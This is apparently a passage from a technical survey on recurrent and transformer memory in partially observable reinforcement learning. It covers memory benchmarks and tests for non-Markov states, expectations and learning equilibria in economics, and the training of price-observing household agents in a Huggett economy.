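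The argument also fails if the household doesn't know how its own choices pay off. Suppose a worker earns 50 a year and wrongly believes that retraining would lead to a job paying 45, when the job would pay 60. If they always take the option that looks best, they never retrain, never discover the mistake and earn 10 a year less than they could. Liang and colleagues prove that any method without exploration can fail in this way when payoffs or the agent's own dynamics are unknown. Health and skills cause a similar problem because they respond to a person's choices but can be partly hidden from that person.

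Large agents affect the prices they face. A fund that sells a large block of shares pushes the price down, so prices from a month without such a sale don't show what the sale would have earned. Governments and central banks change the hidden state through taxes and interest rates, and households do too when many of them change their behaviour together. For such agents, past data are informative mainly about the policies in force at the time.

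A central bank could face a problem like the lock if inflation expectations fell only after it had chosen the right one of two settings in each of twenty quarters, and nothing it observed changed before then. Each attempt would take five years. Surveys of expectations would help if they showed progress during that time, as a red light would help the agent at the lock.

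## Recurrent networks and transformers as memory

Windows, traces and automata summarize the past in a form that a designer picks in advance. A neural network can instead learn both how to summarize the past and how to act from the same experience, and most deep reinforcement learning with hidden states now works this way.

### Two ways to keep the past

A recurrent network stores a fixed-length list of numbers and updates it after every observation. Engineers call this list the network's hidden state, but "memory vector" is clearer here because the list belongs to the agent, not the environment. Further layers turn the memory vector into action values or action probabilities.

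The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular design, updates its memory vector h by

h ← (1 − z) h + z h̃

The candidate h̃ is a new value computed from the observation and the old memory. The gate z, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old memory the candidate replaces. If z were constant and h̃ were the observation, the network's memory would be a memory trace with λ = 1 − z. But the network also computes z from the observation and the old memory. In the T-maze, z can be near 1 when the agent sees the colour and near 0 in the corridor, so the colour does not fade. The long short-term memory (LSTM) is an older design with similar gates.

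A linear recurrent unit (LRU), which belongs to the family of state-space models, has no gates and resembles a bundle of traces, each fading at its own rate. Writing beliefs as log-odds, log(b/(1 − b)), helps explain why it works. In the two-regime economy, a high rate adds log 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds of a strong economy and a low rate subtracts it. Because the regime may change between quarters, the log-odds are then multiplied by 0.75 at a belief of 0.80 and by 0.67 at 0.92. A linear unit uses one constant factor, which is nearly right. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a general theory of this kind for hidden states that change slowly.

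A transformer keeps the recent observations themselves. At each step it gives every stored observation a relevance score, turns the scores into weights proportional to exp(score), and takes the weighted average. If the T-maze has 1,500 tiles and the colour scores 10 points more than every other observation, the colour gets 94 percent of the weight, whereas a trace with λ = 0.999 would leave it about 0.02 percent. But the transformer has to store the whole window, and 1,500 observations form more than a million pairs to compare.

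### One training step

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, trained a recurrent network with Q-learning. The agent stores its past episodes in a replay memory. A training step then has four parts:

1. Pick a stored episode at random, and a random stretch of ten steps within it.
2. Run the network through the stretch, computing the memory vector and the action values at each step.
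3. Compute the Q-learning target at each step, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action according to an older copy of the network.
4. Change the weights to bring the estimates closer to the targets, tracing each error back through all the earlier memory updates in the stretch.

The fourth part, backpropagation through time, can use a reward to adjust what the network remembers. Suppose an agent in the two-regime economy has a one-number memory, h ← λh + (1 − λ)y, with λ = 0.5 and h starting at 0. It estimates the payoff from investing as 3h − 2 and ignores later payoffs because its choice does not affect them. After high, low and high rates, h is 0.625 and the estimate is −0.125. The agent invests anyway, to explore, and earns 1, so the error is 1.125. The derivative of the estimate with respect to λ, traced back through all three quarters, is −2.25. With a step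 size of 0.01, λ changes by 0.01 × 1.125 × (−2.25) ≈ −0.025, to 0.475. This gives the latest rate slightly more weight and raises the estimate to −0.07. The same step would also change the 3 and the −2.

#### Stale memory

A replayed stretch usually starts in the middle of an episode, so the network needs an initial memory vector. Hausknecht and Stone set it to zero. The agent could also save its memory vectors with the episode, but they go out of date as the weights change during training. Kapturowski and colleagues studied this problem, which they call recurrent state staleness, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

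In the one-number example, suppose λ was 0.5 when the agent saw three high rates after a long run of low ones, so it saved h = 0.875. If λ has since risen to 0.8, the same rates would give 0.488. Starting from 0.875 trains the agent on a memory it would no longer form from those rates, and starting from zero is no better.

Burn-in, a common remedy, runs the network through some earlier observations before learning begins on the rest of the stretch. Ten observations shrink either error to about 0.05 or less, for the same reason that a stable filter forgets its starting belief. Burn-in fails in a long T-maze because the agent saw the colour before the replayed stretch began. Replaying whole episodes avoids the problem, but makes the steps in each update less varied. Hausknecht and Stone tried replaying whole episodes and replaying stretches, and found similar performance. Proximal policy optimisation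 (PPO) learns only from fresh experience, so its memory vectors are never far out of date.

#### Learning by prediction

Rare rewards can give an agent little to learn from. A world model is a network that also learns to predict what the agent will observe, and the agent can use it to practise on imagined experience. In the widely used Dreamer programs, a recurrent network summarises past observations and then assigns probabilities to possible hidden situations. The survey *World Models* (2026) interprets these probabilities as a belief state. In the two-regime economy, an agent that holds learns nothing from its payoff of 0, but it can still learn from predicting the rate each quarter. The model also has to predict payoffs.

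### Remembering and assigning credit

A task can require an agent to remember something it saw long ago, or to work out that a reward today came from an action it took long ago. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define a length for each requirement:

- The memory length is the number of recent observations needed to predict rewards and the next observation as well as the full history does.
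- The credit assignment length is the number of steps before the best action's total reward overtakes that of every worse action.

A household that hears in January about a tax cut coming in December has to remember it for eleven months. A worker who gives up 50 this year for a course that raises pay by 10 in every later year doesn't need a long memory, but comes out ahead only in the seventh year.

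Ni and colleagues built two T-mazes to separate memory from credit assignment. In the passive maze, the agent sees the signal where it starts and gets a small penalty immediately for any wrong step in the corridor, so the credit assignment length is 1 however long the corridor is. In the active maze, the signal is one step to the left of the start. The reward for taking that step comes only at the far end, so the memory and credit assignment lengths both equal the length of the episode.

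Transformer agents solved the passive maze at every memory length up to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents did worse than guessing from about 250 steps. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. The transformers' success in the passive maze shows that they had enough memory, so credit assignment must have been the obstacle. They did better than LSTMs at credit lengths of around 100, but adding layers did not extend this advantage to long credit lengths. On simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities, which need only a short memory, transformers mostly learned more slowly than LSTMs.

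### From 2015 to 2021

Hausknecht and Stone tested their recurrent network on Atari video games, where a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving. The standard deep Q-network received the last four screens at once, while theirs received one at a time. In nine games the two did about equally well on average. The recurrent network scored 2,875 in Frostbite against the deep Q-network's 519, but 3,269 in Beam Rider against 6,923. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence gave no systematic advantage over receiving several screens at once when the game was fully visible. When half the screens went blank at random after training, the recurrent network lost less of its score than the deep Q-network did.

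Four years later, Kapturowski and colleagues' recurrent agent quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games and exceeded human performance in 52 of them.

Researchers still believed that general recurrent agents were worse than methods designed for particular kinds of hidden information. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) compared a carefully tuned recurrent agent with such methods on 21 tasks from six earlier studies. The recurrent agent learned faster and reached higher scores on 18 of them. Much of the specialised methods' apparent advantage had therefore come from comparisons with poorly tuned recurrent agents.

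### Benchmarks built to require memory

*POPGym* (2023) collected 15 partially observable tasks and 13 kinds of memory, which made large comparisons possible. But high scores on such tasks do not always come from better memory.

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, illustrate this with simulated robots. Recurrent agents that saw only part of the robot's state often outperformed memoryless agents that saw all of it, so something other than missing information was limiting the memoryless agents. Tao and colleagues therefore require a benchmark task to be memory improvable, meaning that the same learning method does better when it receives more information about the state. Their benchmark, POBAX, includes a version of Battleship in which the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A GRU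 agent, a transformer agent and a GRU agent with an added training objective, each run 30 times, all scored between the memoryless agent and the better-informed one.

The measured benefit of memory depends on which better-informed agent is the benchmark. In the two-regime economy, an agent that remembers three rates closes only 22 percent of the gap between a memoryless agent and one that sees the regime, but about 90 percent of the part of that gap that memory can close.

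Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built a fully visible and a partly hidden version of each of ten games. For each kind of memory, they measured the observability gap, which is how much lower an agent with memory scores when part of the game is hidden, and the memory bias, which is how much adding memory changes the score when nothing is hidden.

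Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory. Two of these, Gated Delta Nets and a simplified GRU, scored almost the same on the hidden versions, 0.469 and 0.471. But Gated Delta Nets were better at recovering the hidden information, with an observability gap 0.090 smaller, and harder to train, with a memory bias 0.091 more negative. All seven had a negative memory bias. The LRU had the highest overall score, though they expect that other settings could change the ranking.

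#### Does the memory need training?

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it.

| Test | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym, 18 settings | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| robots with hidden positions or velocities | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
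| POPGym Arcade, four games | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |
| longest delay with perfect recall of one bit | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |

A random recurrent network records the past in a scrambled form, and the trained layers learn to decode it. The result is consistent with the success of memory traces, which also update memory by a rule fixed in advance. It may not extend to every task. Wang, He and Jin cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen networks failed at tasks that involved counting.

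#### World models

The results for world models depend heavily on the task. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) compares several agents on small, partially observed grid worlds. The first three agents in the table practised for 1,000 episodes. The last, which uses a language model to propose the POMDP, needed only three episodes.

| Task | Best possible | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with demonstrations | GRU with PPO | POMDP proposed by a language model |
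|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.922 | 0.899 | 0.867 | 0.834 | 0.922 |
| Corners | 0.865 | 0.701 | 0.680 | 0.490 | 0.582 |
| Lava | 0.727 | 0.000 | 0.257 | 0.048 | 0.594 |
| Unlock | 0.780 | 0.000 | 0.623 | 0.285 | 0.357 |
| Four rooms | 0.639 | 0.000 | 0.480 | 0.000 | 0.433 |

DreamerV3 earned no reward on three tasks without demonstrations but did much better with them. This suggests that it had trouble finding the reward rather than remembering what it saw.

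Memory Maze is a harder test in which the agent has to remember where things are in random three-dimensional mazes. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains world models for 100 million steps and then keeps adjusting them during the test. On the largest mazes, this raised the score of the world model R2I from 42.0 to 54.1, while people score 67.7.

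### Testing whether an agent needs more memory

Researchers can include the better-informed agent in these comparisons only because they control the simulation. An agent in an unfamiliar environment needs a test that uses only its own experience.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) compares two estimates of the same policy's value. One looks a single step ahead, as Q-learning does, and the other averages the total rewards that followed. If the agent's state is Markov, the two agree once they have converged. TD(λ) covers the range between them, with λ = 0 for the one-step estimate and λ = 1 for the average of total rewards. This λ is unrelated to the fading rate of a trace. The lambda discrepancy is the difference between the estimates for two values of λ.

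For example, take the policy of investing whenever the latest rate is high. For an agent that remembers only that rate, the one-step estimate is 1.06 too low after a high rate and 1.06 too high after a low one. The discrepancy shrinks as the agent remembers more:

| What the agent remembers | Typical difference between the two estimates |
|---|---|
| last rate | 1.06 |
| last two rates | 0.84 |
| last three rates | 0.57 |
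| exact belief | 0 |

(The typical difference is the root mean square over all quarters.) The test correctly shows that three rates are not a Markov state. But a longer memory would barely increase the agent's earnings, so a large discrepancy does not mean more memory would improve decisions much.

Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy reveals a discrepancy, almost every policy does, but in rare cases none does. In one example, the agent sees two colours in turn and then has to choose up or down, and the right choice depends on whether the colours match. Neither colour predicts anything by itself, so both estimates are always zero and no discrepancy appears, although an agent that remembered the colours could win every time. Adding one bit of randomly chosen memory almost always reveals a discrepancy.

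Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy as a training signal, giving a GRU agent two value estimates and penalising the difference between them. This agent did significantly better than an ordinary GRU agent on all four large test problems, including Battleship and a version of PacMan in which the agent has only short-range sensors.

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether observations depend on more of the past than the latest one. This test can give a false alarm if, for example, a television is in view, because a programme's next scene depends on earlier ones but has no effect on rewards. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring that agents with memory earn higher rewards than agents without it, and that their actions depend on the past.

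*Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (2025) measures how far back a trained policy's choices depend on what it observed. This shows how much memory the agent uses, which may differ from how much it needs. In the fully visible games of POPGym Arcade, an agent needs only the current screen, yet Wang and colleagues found that screens from the first two thirds of an episode affected the value estimates with all seven kinds of memory.

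### What the benchmarks leave out

POPGym Arcade assumes that an agent with perfect memory could work out the hidden state exactly, but a household may be unable to work out the exact distribution of wealth, however long its record of prices.

Prices in an economy can change because other people learn and revise their plans. POBAX leaves unknown opponents to other benchmarks, and the hidden rules of its games do not change for this reason.

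The benchmarks also give agents far more experience than a household could have. Wang, He and Jin trained their POPGym agents for 20 million steps each, which would be five million years of quarterly data.

Rare events may be the most serious omission. When Wang and colleagues added noise to one past screen, the change stayed in the trained agents' memory and altered their choices long afterwards. Shuffling the first few screens of an episode had similar effects. A financial crisis, which is unlike anything in an agent's training, could distort its decisions in the same way for years. Wang and colleagues did not test world models, which might be less vulnerable because they also learn to predict observations.

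The benchmarks are harder than a household's problem in one respect. In Battleship, the agent finds the ships only by choosing where to shoot, whereas a price-taking household sees the same prices whatever it does.

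## Equilibrium when everyone sees only part of the economy

A single learner in a fixed POMDP has a best policy to aim for. In an economy full of learners, the best policy changes as they learn. One household's saving doesn't affect the interest rate, but the saving of all households together determines it, so when many households learn and revise their plans, they change the process they are learning about.

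### Games with hidden states

A partially observed Markov game is a POMDP with several players. Each player has its own actions and observations. Everyone's actions affect the next hidden state, which has probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), and each player's reward, rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). A policy maps a player's own history to actions. The players are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them can earn more by changing policy while the others keep theirs. If all players receive the same reward, the game is a decentralized POMDP, which describes a team.

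As long as the other players keep their policies fixed, each player faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes what the others remember, because their memories determine what they do next.

Suppose two investors, Ann and Ben, want to know whether the economy is strong, which has probability 0.5. Each privately sees a separate survey that is right with probability 0.8. Ann's survey says "strong", so her belief is 0.80. Ben's survey says the same with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so she expects his belief to be 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 ≈ 0.61. By the same reasoning, she expects his estimate of her belief to be about 0.54, and this sequence of beliefs about beliefs continues without end. If Ann's profit depends on whether Ben invests, and his on whether she does, every number in the sequence can affect her decision.

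After one survey, the whole list of beliefs follows from what Ann saw. After many quarters of private surveys, each level of beliefs may depend on the past surveys with different weights, and then no short summary covers all the levels. If Ann and Ben read the same published survey, every level is the same. Ann knows that Ben's belief is 0.80, that he knows hers is 0.80, and so on.

Some results for single learners carry over to games. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) proves that weakly revealing observations let players find an approximate equilibrium from a polynomial amount of data if there are few players. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Nash equilibrium is unlikely, however, because the problem is PPAD-hard even in a one-shot game without hidden states (*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in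 Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, 2026). Sharing information helps here too. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) gives an algorithm that learns an approximate equilibrium with quasi-polynomial time and data if players share some of their information and their observations are informative enough.

### Forecasting the forecasts of others

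Economists encountered the same regress in the 1980s. *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others* (Townsend, 1983) describes firms in separate markets. Demand in each market shifts by θ + ε, where θ is common to all markets and persists, while ε is local and lasts one period. A firm chooses its capital one period ahead, and large adjustments are expensive, so it has to forecast prices in its own market. Its forecast depends on θ, which it can estimate better by looking at prices in other markets.

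In one version of the model, each firm also sees the average price across markets, with some measurement error. This price depends on θ and on average output, and average output depends on firms' earlier forecasts. To infer θ from the price, a firm has to estimate the other firms' forecasts, which depend on what those firms thought about everyone's forecasts, and so on without end. Townsend's firms are all price-takers, so the regress does not require anyone to act strategically.

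Townsend also found a version without the regress, in which firms in one market see only their own market, while firms in a second market also see the first market's price. The second group has to model the first group's forecasts, but not the other way round, so Kalman filters applied one after another solve the problem.

#### What a shared price reveals

Chahrour and Jurado (2024), in *Revisiting the Forecasts of Others*, prove that the regress has no effect if firms see the average price without error. With two markets and the parameter values from one of their numerical examples, the average price is

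this period's average demand shock − 0.022 × last period's − 0.022 × the one before − …

A firm that knows the past shocks can subtract their effects and read off the current one. This was not possible in the earlier example, where a shock moved a price by one unit at first and two units later. Chahrour and Jurado show that the calculation always works in Townsend's model, and that the firms then invest exactly as they would if they had pooled all their information. Pearlman and Sargent's *Knowing the Forecasts of Others* (2005) had already shown, for one version of the model, that firms know each other's forecasts because they all make the same one. Robert Lucas had avoided the regress in 1975 by assuming that people pool their forecasts.

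When the price is measured with error, the regress of forecasting others' forecasts returns, and Chahrour and Jurado prove that no finite list of variables can then describe the equilibrium. The difference may be small in practice. When they replaced the noisy price with a noisy signal of the common demand shock, which involves no forecasts of forecasts, the model's predictions in their example barely changed.

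The shared price also has to be the right average. In a three-sector example, the sectors respond to the common shock with strengths of −1, 1 and 2. If firms see an average that accounts for these differences, a temporary rise in demand in the first sector leads the second to cut output. If they see a simple average, the second sector raises output, because its firms partly mistake the higher average for a common boom.

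#### Players who can influence beliefs

A large player can also try to change what others believe. Babichenko (2026), in *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, avoids the endless list of beliefs about beliefs by tracking each player's beliefs about the random shocks that drive the game. In poker, the shock is the order of the shuffled cards. In Ann's case, the shocks are the regime and the errors in the two surveys. Her beliefs about these determine what she thinks Ben saw, and therefore what she thinks he believes.

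In one of Babichenko's games, one player pushes a variable towards +1 and the other pushes it towards −1, and each sees it only with noise. Sharing their signals lowers both players' costs. The gain is about ten times as large as when both want the same value, because sharing also reduces the incentive to mislead. This incentive disappears when a player's actions don't affect what others see, as is the case for a price-taking household.

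Households are also closer to the published-survey case than to Townsend's firms, because they all see the same interest rate and wage. A household that forecasts prices directly from past prices needs no beliefs about other people's beliefs. If enough households use the same rule, their forecasts still affect prices.

### A wrong rule that fits the data

John Muth introduced rational expectations in 1961 with a market in which producers have to decide how much to supply before they know the price. A version with farmers shows how a forecasting rule can create the data that support it. If farmers expect a high price, they plant more, and the price falls. Measured as deviations from long-run averages, and with supply and demand equally sensitive to price,

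price = shortage − farmers' forecast

The shortage x is high after a bad harvest and persists according to xₜ = 0.8xₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where ε has variance 1. The rational price forecast is 0.4xₜ₋₁. If farmers use it, the price is xₜ − 0.4xₜ₋₁, which averages 0.4xₜ₋₁, as they expected.

Now suppose farmers don't follow shortages and simply forecast half of last year's price. The price is then xₜ − 0.5pₜ₋₁, and substituting for x gives

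pₜ = 0.3pₜ₋₁ + 0.4pₜ₋₂ + εₜ

If a farmer fits a line through past pairs of consecutive prices, its slope is 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5, which matches the rule even though the rule is wrong. A farmer who also used the price from two years ago could lower the variance of the forecast errors from 1.19 to 1. The rule also raises the variance of prices to 1.59, compared with 1.44 under rational expectations.

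Most other coefficients would not survive. If farmers forecast 0.6 times last year's price, the data would show a slope of about 0.38.

### Kinds of equilibrium

Economists have several names for situations in which beliefs and prices fit together, and the concepts differ in what they demand of beliefs.

| Equilibrium | What it requires of beliefs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | nothing | farmers expect a price 3 above average for no reason, and the price is x − 3 |
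| Internally rational | consistent probabilities, which people use to plan ahead | a family is sure that house prices rise by 5 percent a year and plans accordingly |
| Self-confirming | agreement with what people observe, though perhaps not with what they rarely or never see | a worker wrongly thinks retraining would lower their pay, so they never retrain |
| Restricted perceptions | the best rule among rules that leave out relevant information | farmers forecast half of last year's price |
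| Consistent expectations | an autoregressive rule whose autocorrelations match the data | the same farmers, who match the first autocorrelation |
| Rational expectations | the true probabilities | farmers forecast 0.4 times last year's shortage |

In all of these equilibrium concepts, people do as well as they can given their beliefs, and markets clear. John Hicks and Erik Lindahl developed the idea of temporary equilibrium in 1939. Moll orders the concepts from general to special, so every internally rational equilibrium is a temporary one, and every self-confirming equilibrium is internally rational. The last three in the table are special cases of self-confirming equilibrium. A restricted perceptions equilibrium is never a rational expectations equilibrium, because the forecasting rules people can use in it don't include the rational forecast.

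This ordering depends on a lenient reading of "agreement". The farmers check only whether their errors are related to last year's price. The errors pass that check, but they are related to the price two years ago. Game theorists usually require self-confirming beliefs to be right about everything that happens in equilibrium, and the farmers' beliefs would fail that test.

In Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's Berk-Nash equilibrium (2016), each player in a game has a set of possible models, which may not include the true one. Players act optimally on the models in their sets that best fit the data generated by their own behaviour, meaning the models that make those data most probable. If the sets include the true model but players never see the evidence that would correct their mistakes, the equilibrium is self-confirming. With normally distributed errors, the best-fitting model is the one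 with the smallest squared errors, so the farmers' rule is also a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

Yang and colleagues adapt restricted perceptions to households that see only part of the economy. A household's policy may depend on its own wealth and income, the economy-wide shock and current prices, but not on the distribution of wealth or on past prices. In equilibrium, no other policy of this kind gives higher expected lifetime utility, markets clear, and the wealth distribution changes as the policy implies. Unlike the farmers, these households never state a forecast. Their policy only has to produce good decisions, so it can tolerate forecast errors that barely lower lifetime utility.

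Oblivious equilibrium simplifies the analysis of industries with many firms, none of them dominant. Each firm ignores its rivals' current situations and responds to their long-run average. The standard version has no economy-wide shocks, so it cannot describe households in a recession.

### When learning settles

An equilibrium is more plausible if people could reach it by learning. In least-squares learning, people regularly refit a forecasting rule to past data. The simplest rule is the average of past prices, which farmers can update by moving it 1/n of the way towards the nth price.

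Suppose supply responds twice as strongly to price as demand does, so that the price is 12 minus twice farmers' forecast. The rational forecast is 4. If farmers expect 5, the price is 2. If they then expect last year's price to continue, the next price is 8 and the one after that would be −4, so the market breaks down. If they instead average 5 and 2, they expect 3.5 and the price is 5. The average of 5, 2 and 5 is 4, which is the equilibrium. Averaging changes the forecast in smaller steps, which prevents the growing overshoots that full adjustment causes.

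George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja call an equilibrium expectationally stable if beliefs return to it when people gradually move their forecasts towards the prices that those forecasts produce. With one forecast, this requires that raising it by 1 raises the actual price by less than 1. Farmers who expect a higher price plant more, which lowers the price, so their equilibrium is stable. In some asset markets, a higher forecast may instead raise the price. If the price is 4 less than twice the forecast, the rational forecast is again 4, but investors who expect 5 see a price of 6 and raise their forecasts further.

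Stable learning can be very slow. If a rise of 1 in the forecast raises the price by 0.9, the record must become about a thousand times longer each time the gap between the forecast and equilibrium halves.

The wrong rule is also stable. Farmers who refit the coefficient on last year's price and adjust it slightly each year end up at 0.5. A researcher who replaced the coefficient with the newly fitted value each time would alternate between 0.6 and 0.38. Learning leads to a restricted perceptions equilibrium here because the rule cannot express the rational forecast.

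In 1989, Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent used least-squares learning to compute an equilibrium of Townsend's model in which firms forecast from only one period's data. This restriction removes the endless regress but makes the firms' forecasts less accurate.

#### Kinship with Q-learning

Like Q-learning, least-squares learning is a form of stochastic approximation, which moves an estimate part of the way towards a noisy target, here the latest price. In both theories, the step sizes must add up to infinity, so that learning can overcome a bad start, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The estimates then follow the solution of a differential equation and can settle at one of its stable resting points.

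The theorems about Q-learning with an incomplete state assume a fixed exploring policy, so the statistical properties of the data don't change while the agent learns. The farmers' data change whenever they revise their rule. But Q-learning's estimates need not fit the data that its final policy produces. For example, the agent that confused two look-alike states expected to earn 4 and earned −8. That outcome could not be a restricted perceptions equilibrium, in which people's beliefs must fit what happens when they act on them.

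#### When learning does not settle

Learning may not settle if the equilibrium is unstable, or if a constant step size keeps the estimates moving with every new shock. Moll adds that learning may never converge if an economy is complex enough and keeps changing.

Players who learn independently in a game can also keep reacting to one another without ever settling on a policy. Independent learning has been proved to converge in Markov potential games, where a single function measures how much any player gains by changing policy. The 2026 paper on independent learning studies a version with hidden states in which each player's actions affect only its own state. Households do not fit this version, since their wealth depends on interest rates that other households' saving determines.

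### Moll's three criteria

If households don't have rational expectations, economists need some way to choose among the many other things they might believe. Moll proposes three criteria:

- **Tractability.** The household's decision problem should have far fewer state variables than the Master equation.
- **Fit to evidence.** Beliefs should match what researchers know about real expectations, including data from surveys.
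- **Beliefs that respond to the economy.** In a stable environment with a long record of prices, beliefs should be approximately right. In any environment, they should react to changes in policy.

The first criterion excludes some popular theories, such as cognitive discounting, in which people correctly predict whether prices will be above or below normal but underestimate by how much. The usual version starts from the rational forecast and shrinks it, so someone has to compute that forecast first. Moll also excludes theories in which people see little but interpret it with the correct model, as in Lucas's island economy. The criterion therefore allows a household to remember a few prices but not to compute an exact belief about the distribution of wealth.

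The first part of the third criterion depends on what "approximately" means. The variance of the farmers' forecast errors is 19 percent above the minimum, which may or may not matter for their incomes. Moll prefers to measure mistakes by how much they reduce welfare. This measure favours reinforcement learning, and he expects agents that learn from rewards to avoid the mistakes that reduce welfare a lot.

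The look-alike example shows that this is not guaranteed, because Q-learning chose a very poor policy. A price-taker is safer, since its choices don't affect which prices it sees. But it may see too few crises to learn how much its mistakes in one would hurt it. Yang and colleagues say that their method satisfies the first and third criteria but not the second, and they do not offer it as a realistic account of how people learn.

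### The Lucas critique

The second part of the third criterion comes from an argument Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists were using patterns in past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's decision rules depend on the policy in force, so a new policy can change those patterns.

The argument applies to a trained agent. Suppose the government starts importing food after each bad harvest, and shortages no longer carry over from one year to the next. Farmers should then ignore last year's price when forecasting this year's. If they keep giving it a weight of one half, the variance of their forecast errors is 2.33, compared with 1 for farmers who have adjusted. An economist who assumes farmers will keep the old rule predicts a price variance of 1.33 under the new policy, but it will eventually be 1.

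Relearning can take a long time. Suppose the farmers have a century of data from the old regime and weight every year equally. On average, they need nearly sixty more years to bring the coefficient down from 0.5 to 0.25. A constant step size of 0.1 would cut this to three or four years, but their estimate would then typically stay about 0.17 away from the correct value of 0.

#### Replies

One reply is that the economist can retrain the agents under the new policy. Households in the model of Yang and colleagues know their own budgets and income risks, which remain valid unless the policy changes them directly, so they need to relearn only what they have learned about prices. Retraining predicts where the economy ends up, but not how people behave in the years before they have adjusted.

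Retraining can also fail if the agent's memory was chosen for the old regime. Suppose a new storage scheme makes shortages return after two years, so that xₜ = 0.8xₜ₋₂ + εₜ. Farmers who refit their rule find that last year's price doesn't help predict this year's, so they forecast the long-run average every year. The data again support the rule, but the variance of the errors is 2.78, and using the price from two years ago would reduce it to 1. An economist therefore has to reconsider what the agents remember as well as the coefficients in their rule.

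Another approach is to train agents on many policies and treat the current one as part of the hidden state. An agent with a suitable memory can then recognise a policy change from recent prices, as it recognises a returning boom in the two-regime economy. If it also observes policy announcements, it can react before prices move. This works for policies that resemble those in training, but an agent facing a new kind of policy has little relevant experience to guide it. Moll suspects that agents with no understanding of how the economy works may be too simple, and leaves open whether they can meet the third criterion.

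A defender of learning can also question the standard of rational expectations, which assumes that people know from the day a new policy starts how prices will behave under it. Moll argues that after an event like the Covid pandemic, even the best econometricians would have trouble finding the true process. On this view, beliefs must respond to policy but need not be right immediately, and slow adjustment may be realistic. This defence works only if the simulated agents adjust at about the same speed as real people, which cannot be established from the theory of learning alone.

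## Experiments with price-observing agents in model economies

Yang and colleagues study households that choose their consumption based on their own wealth and income, the economy-wide shock and current prices. There is no explicit formula for the probabilities of prices, so they find a good policy for these households by simulating the whole economy many times. Wibault and colleagues extend the method to households that also remember past prices.

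### Structural reinforcement learning

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent starts with no knowledge of its environment. A household in an economic model knows its preferences, its budget and the probabilities of its own income changes, so it has to learn only about prices and economy-wide shocks. Yang and colleagues call their method structural reinforcement learning because it uses this knowledge. The price-taker argument divides the problem in the same way, but in their method every household follows the policy being trained, so the price paths change whenever the policy does.

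In the Huggett economy, the policy is a table. It has 200 levels of wealth, 3 levels of income, 50 levels of the shock and 20 bond prices, so it holds 600,000 consumption choices. Saving follows from the budget. Training has five steps:

1. Fill the table with a rough guess, such as the policy that would be best if incomes and interest rates never changed.
2. Simulate 128 copies of the economy for 170 years. Each year, draw the shock, find the price at which the market clears and move the histogram of wealth and income forward.
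3. Calculate the expected lifetime utility of a household that follows the table along each simulated path.
4. Change the entries of the table in the direction that raises average utility, treating the simulated prices as fixed.
5. Simulate again with the new table, and stop when no entry changes by more than 0.0001.

The simulation ends after 170 years because a discount factor of 0.96 gives later utility a weight below 0.001. The starting histogram stays fixed for the first 50 updates so that a poor initial policy does not distort the population.

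#### Finding the price

A bond costs q today and pays 1 next year, so a lower price means a higher interest rate. The policy table says how much each household would save at every possible price, which makes it a demand schedule as well as a decision rule. Suppose there are only three kinds of household:

| Household | Share of population | Bonds bought if q = 0.97 | Bonds bought if q = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
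| poor | 50% | −0.30 | −0.34 |
| middle | 30% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| rich | 20% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| average | | 0.030 | −0.025 |

One household's bond is another's debt, so average bond holdings must be zero. A straight line between the two averages crosses zero at a bond price of q ≈ 0.9755, an interest rate of about 2.5 percent. If 2 percent of the population moved from poor to rich and households kept the same policy, q would rise to about 0.9785 and the rate would fall to about 2.2 percent. Households would see the new rate but not the move from poor to rich that caused it.

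Older methods usually run a separate equation solver for every simulated period. Here, households condition on the current price, so one multiplication and one interpolation are enough. The program also needs a price early in training, when the policy is still bad, so the initial guess must make households buy fewer bonds when bonds are expensive.

#### Averaging over individual luck

Yang and colleagues' program follows a test group of households that starts out evenly spread over all 600 combinations of wealth and income. If a household's income can take three values next year, the program splits the household among them in proportion to their probabilities. A standard policy gradient method would instead follow single households, each with its own lucky and unlucky years, and estimate from their experience which choices turn out well.

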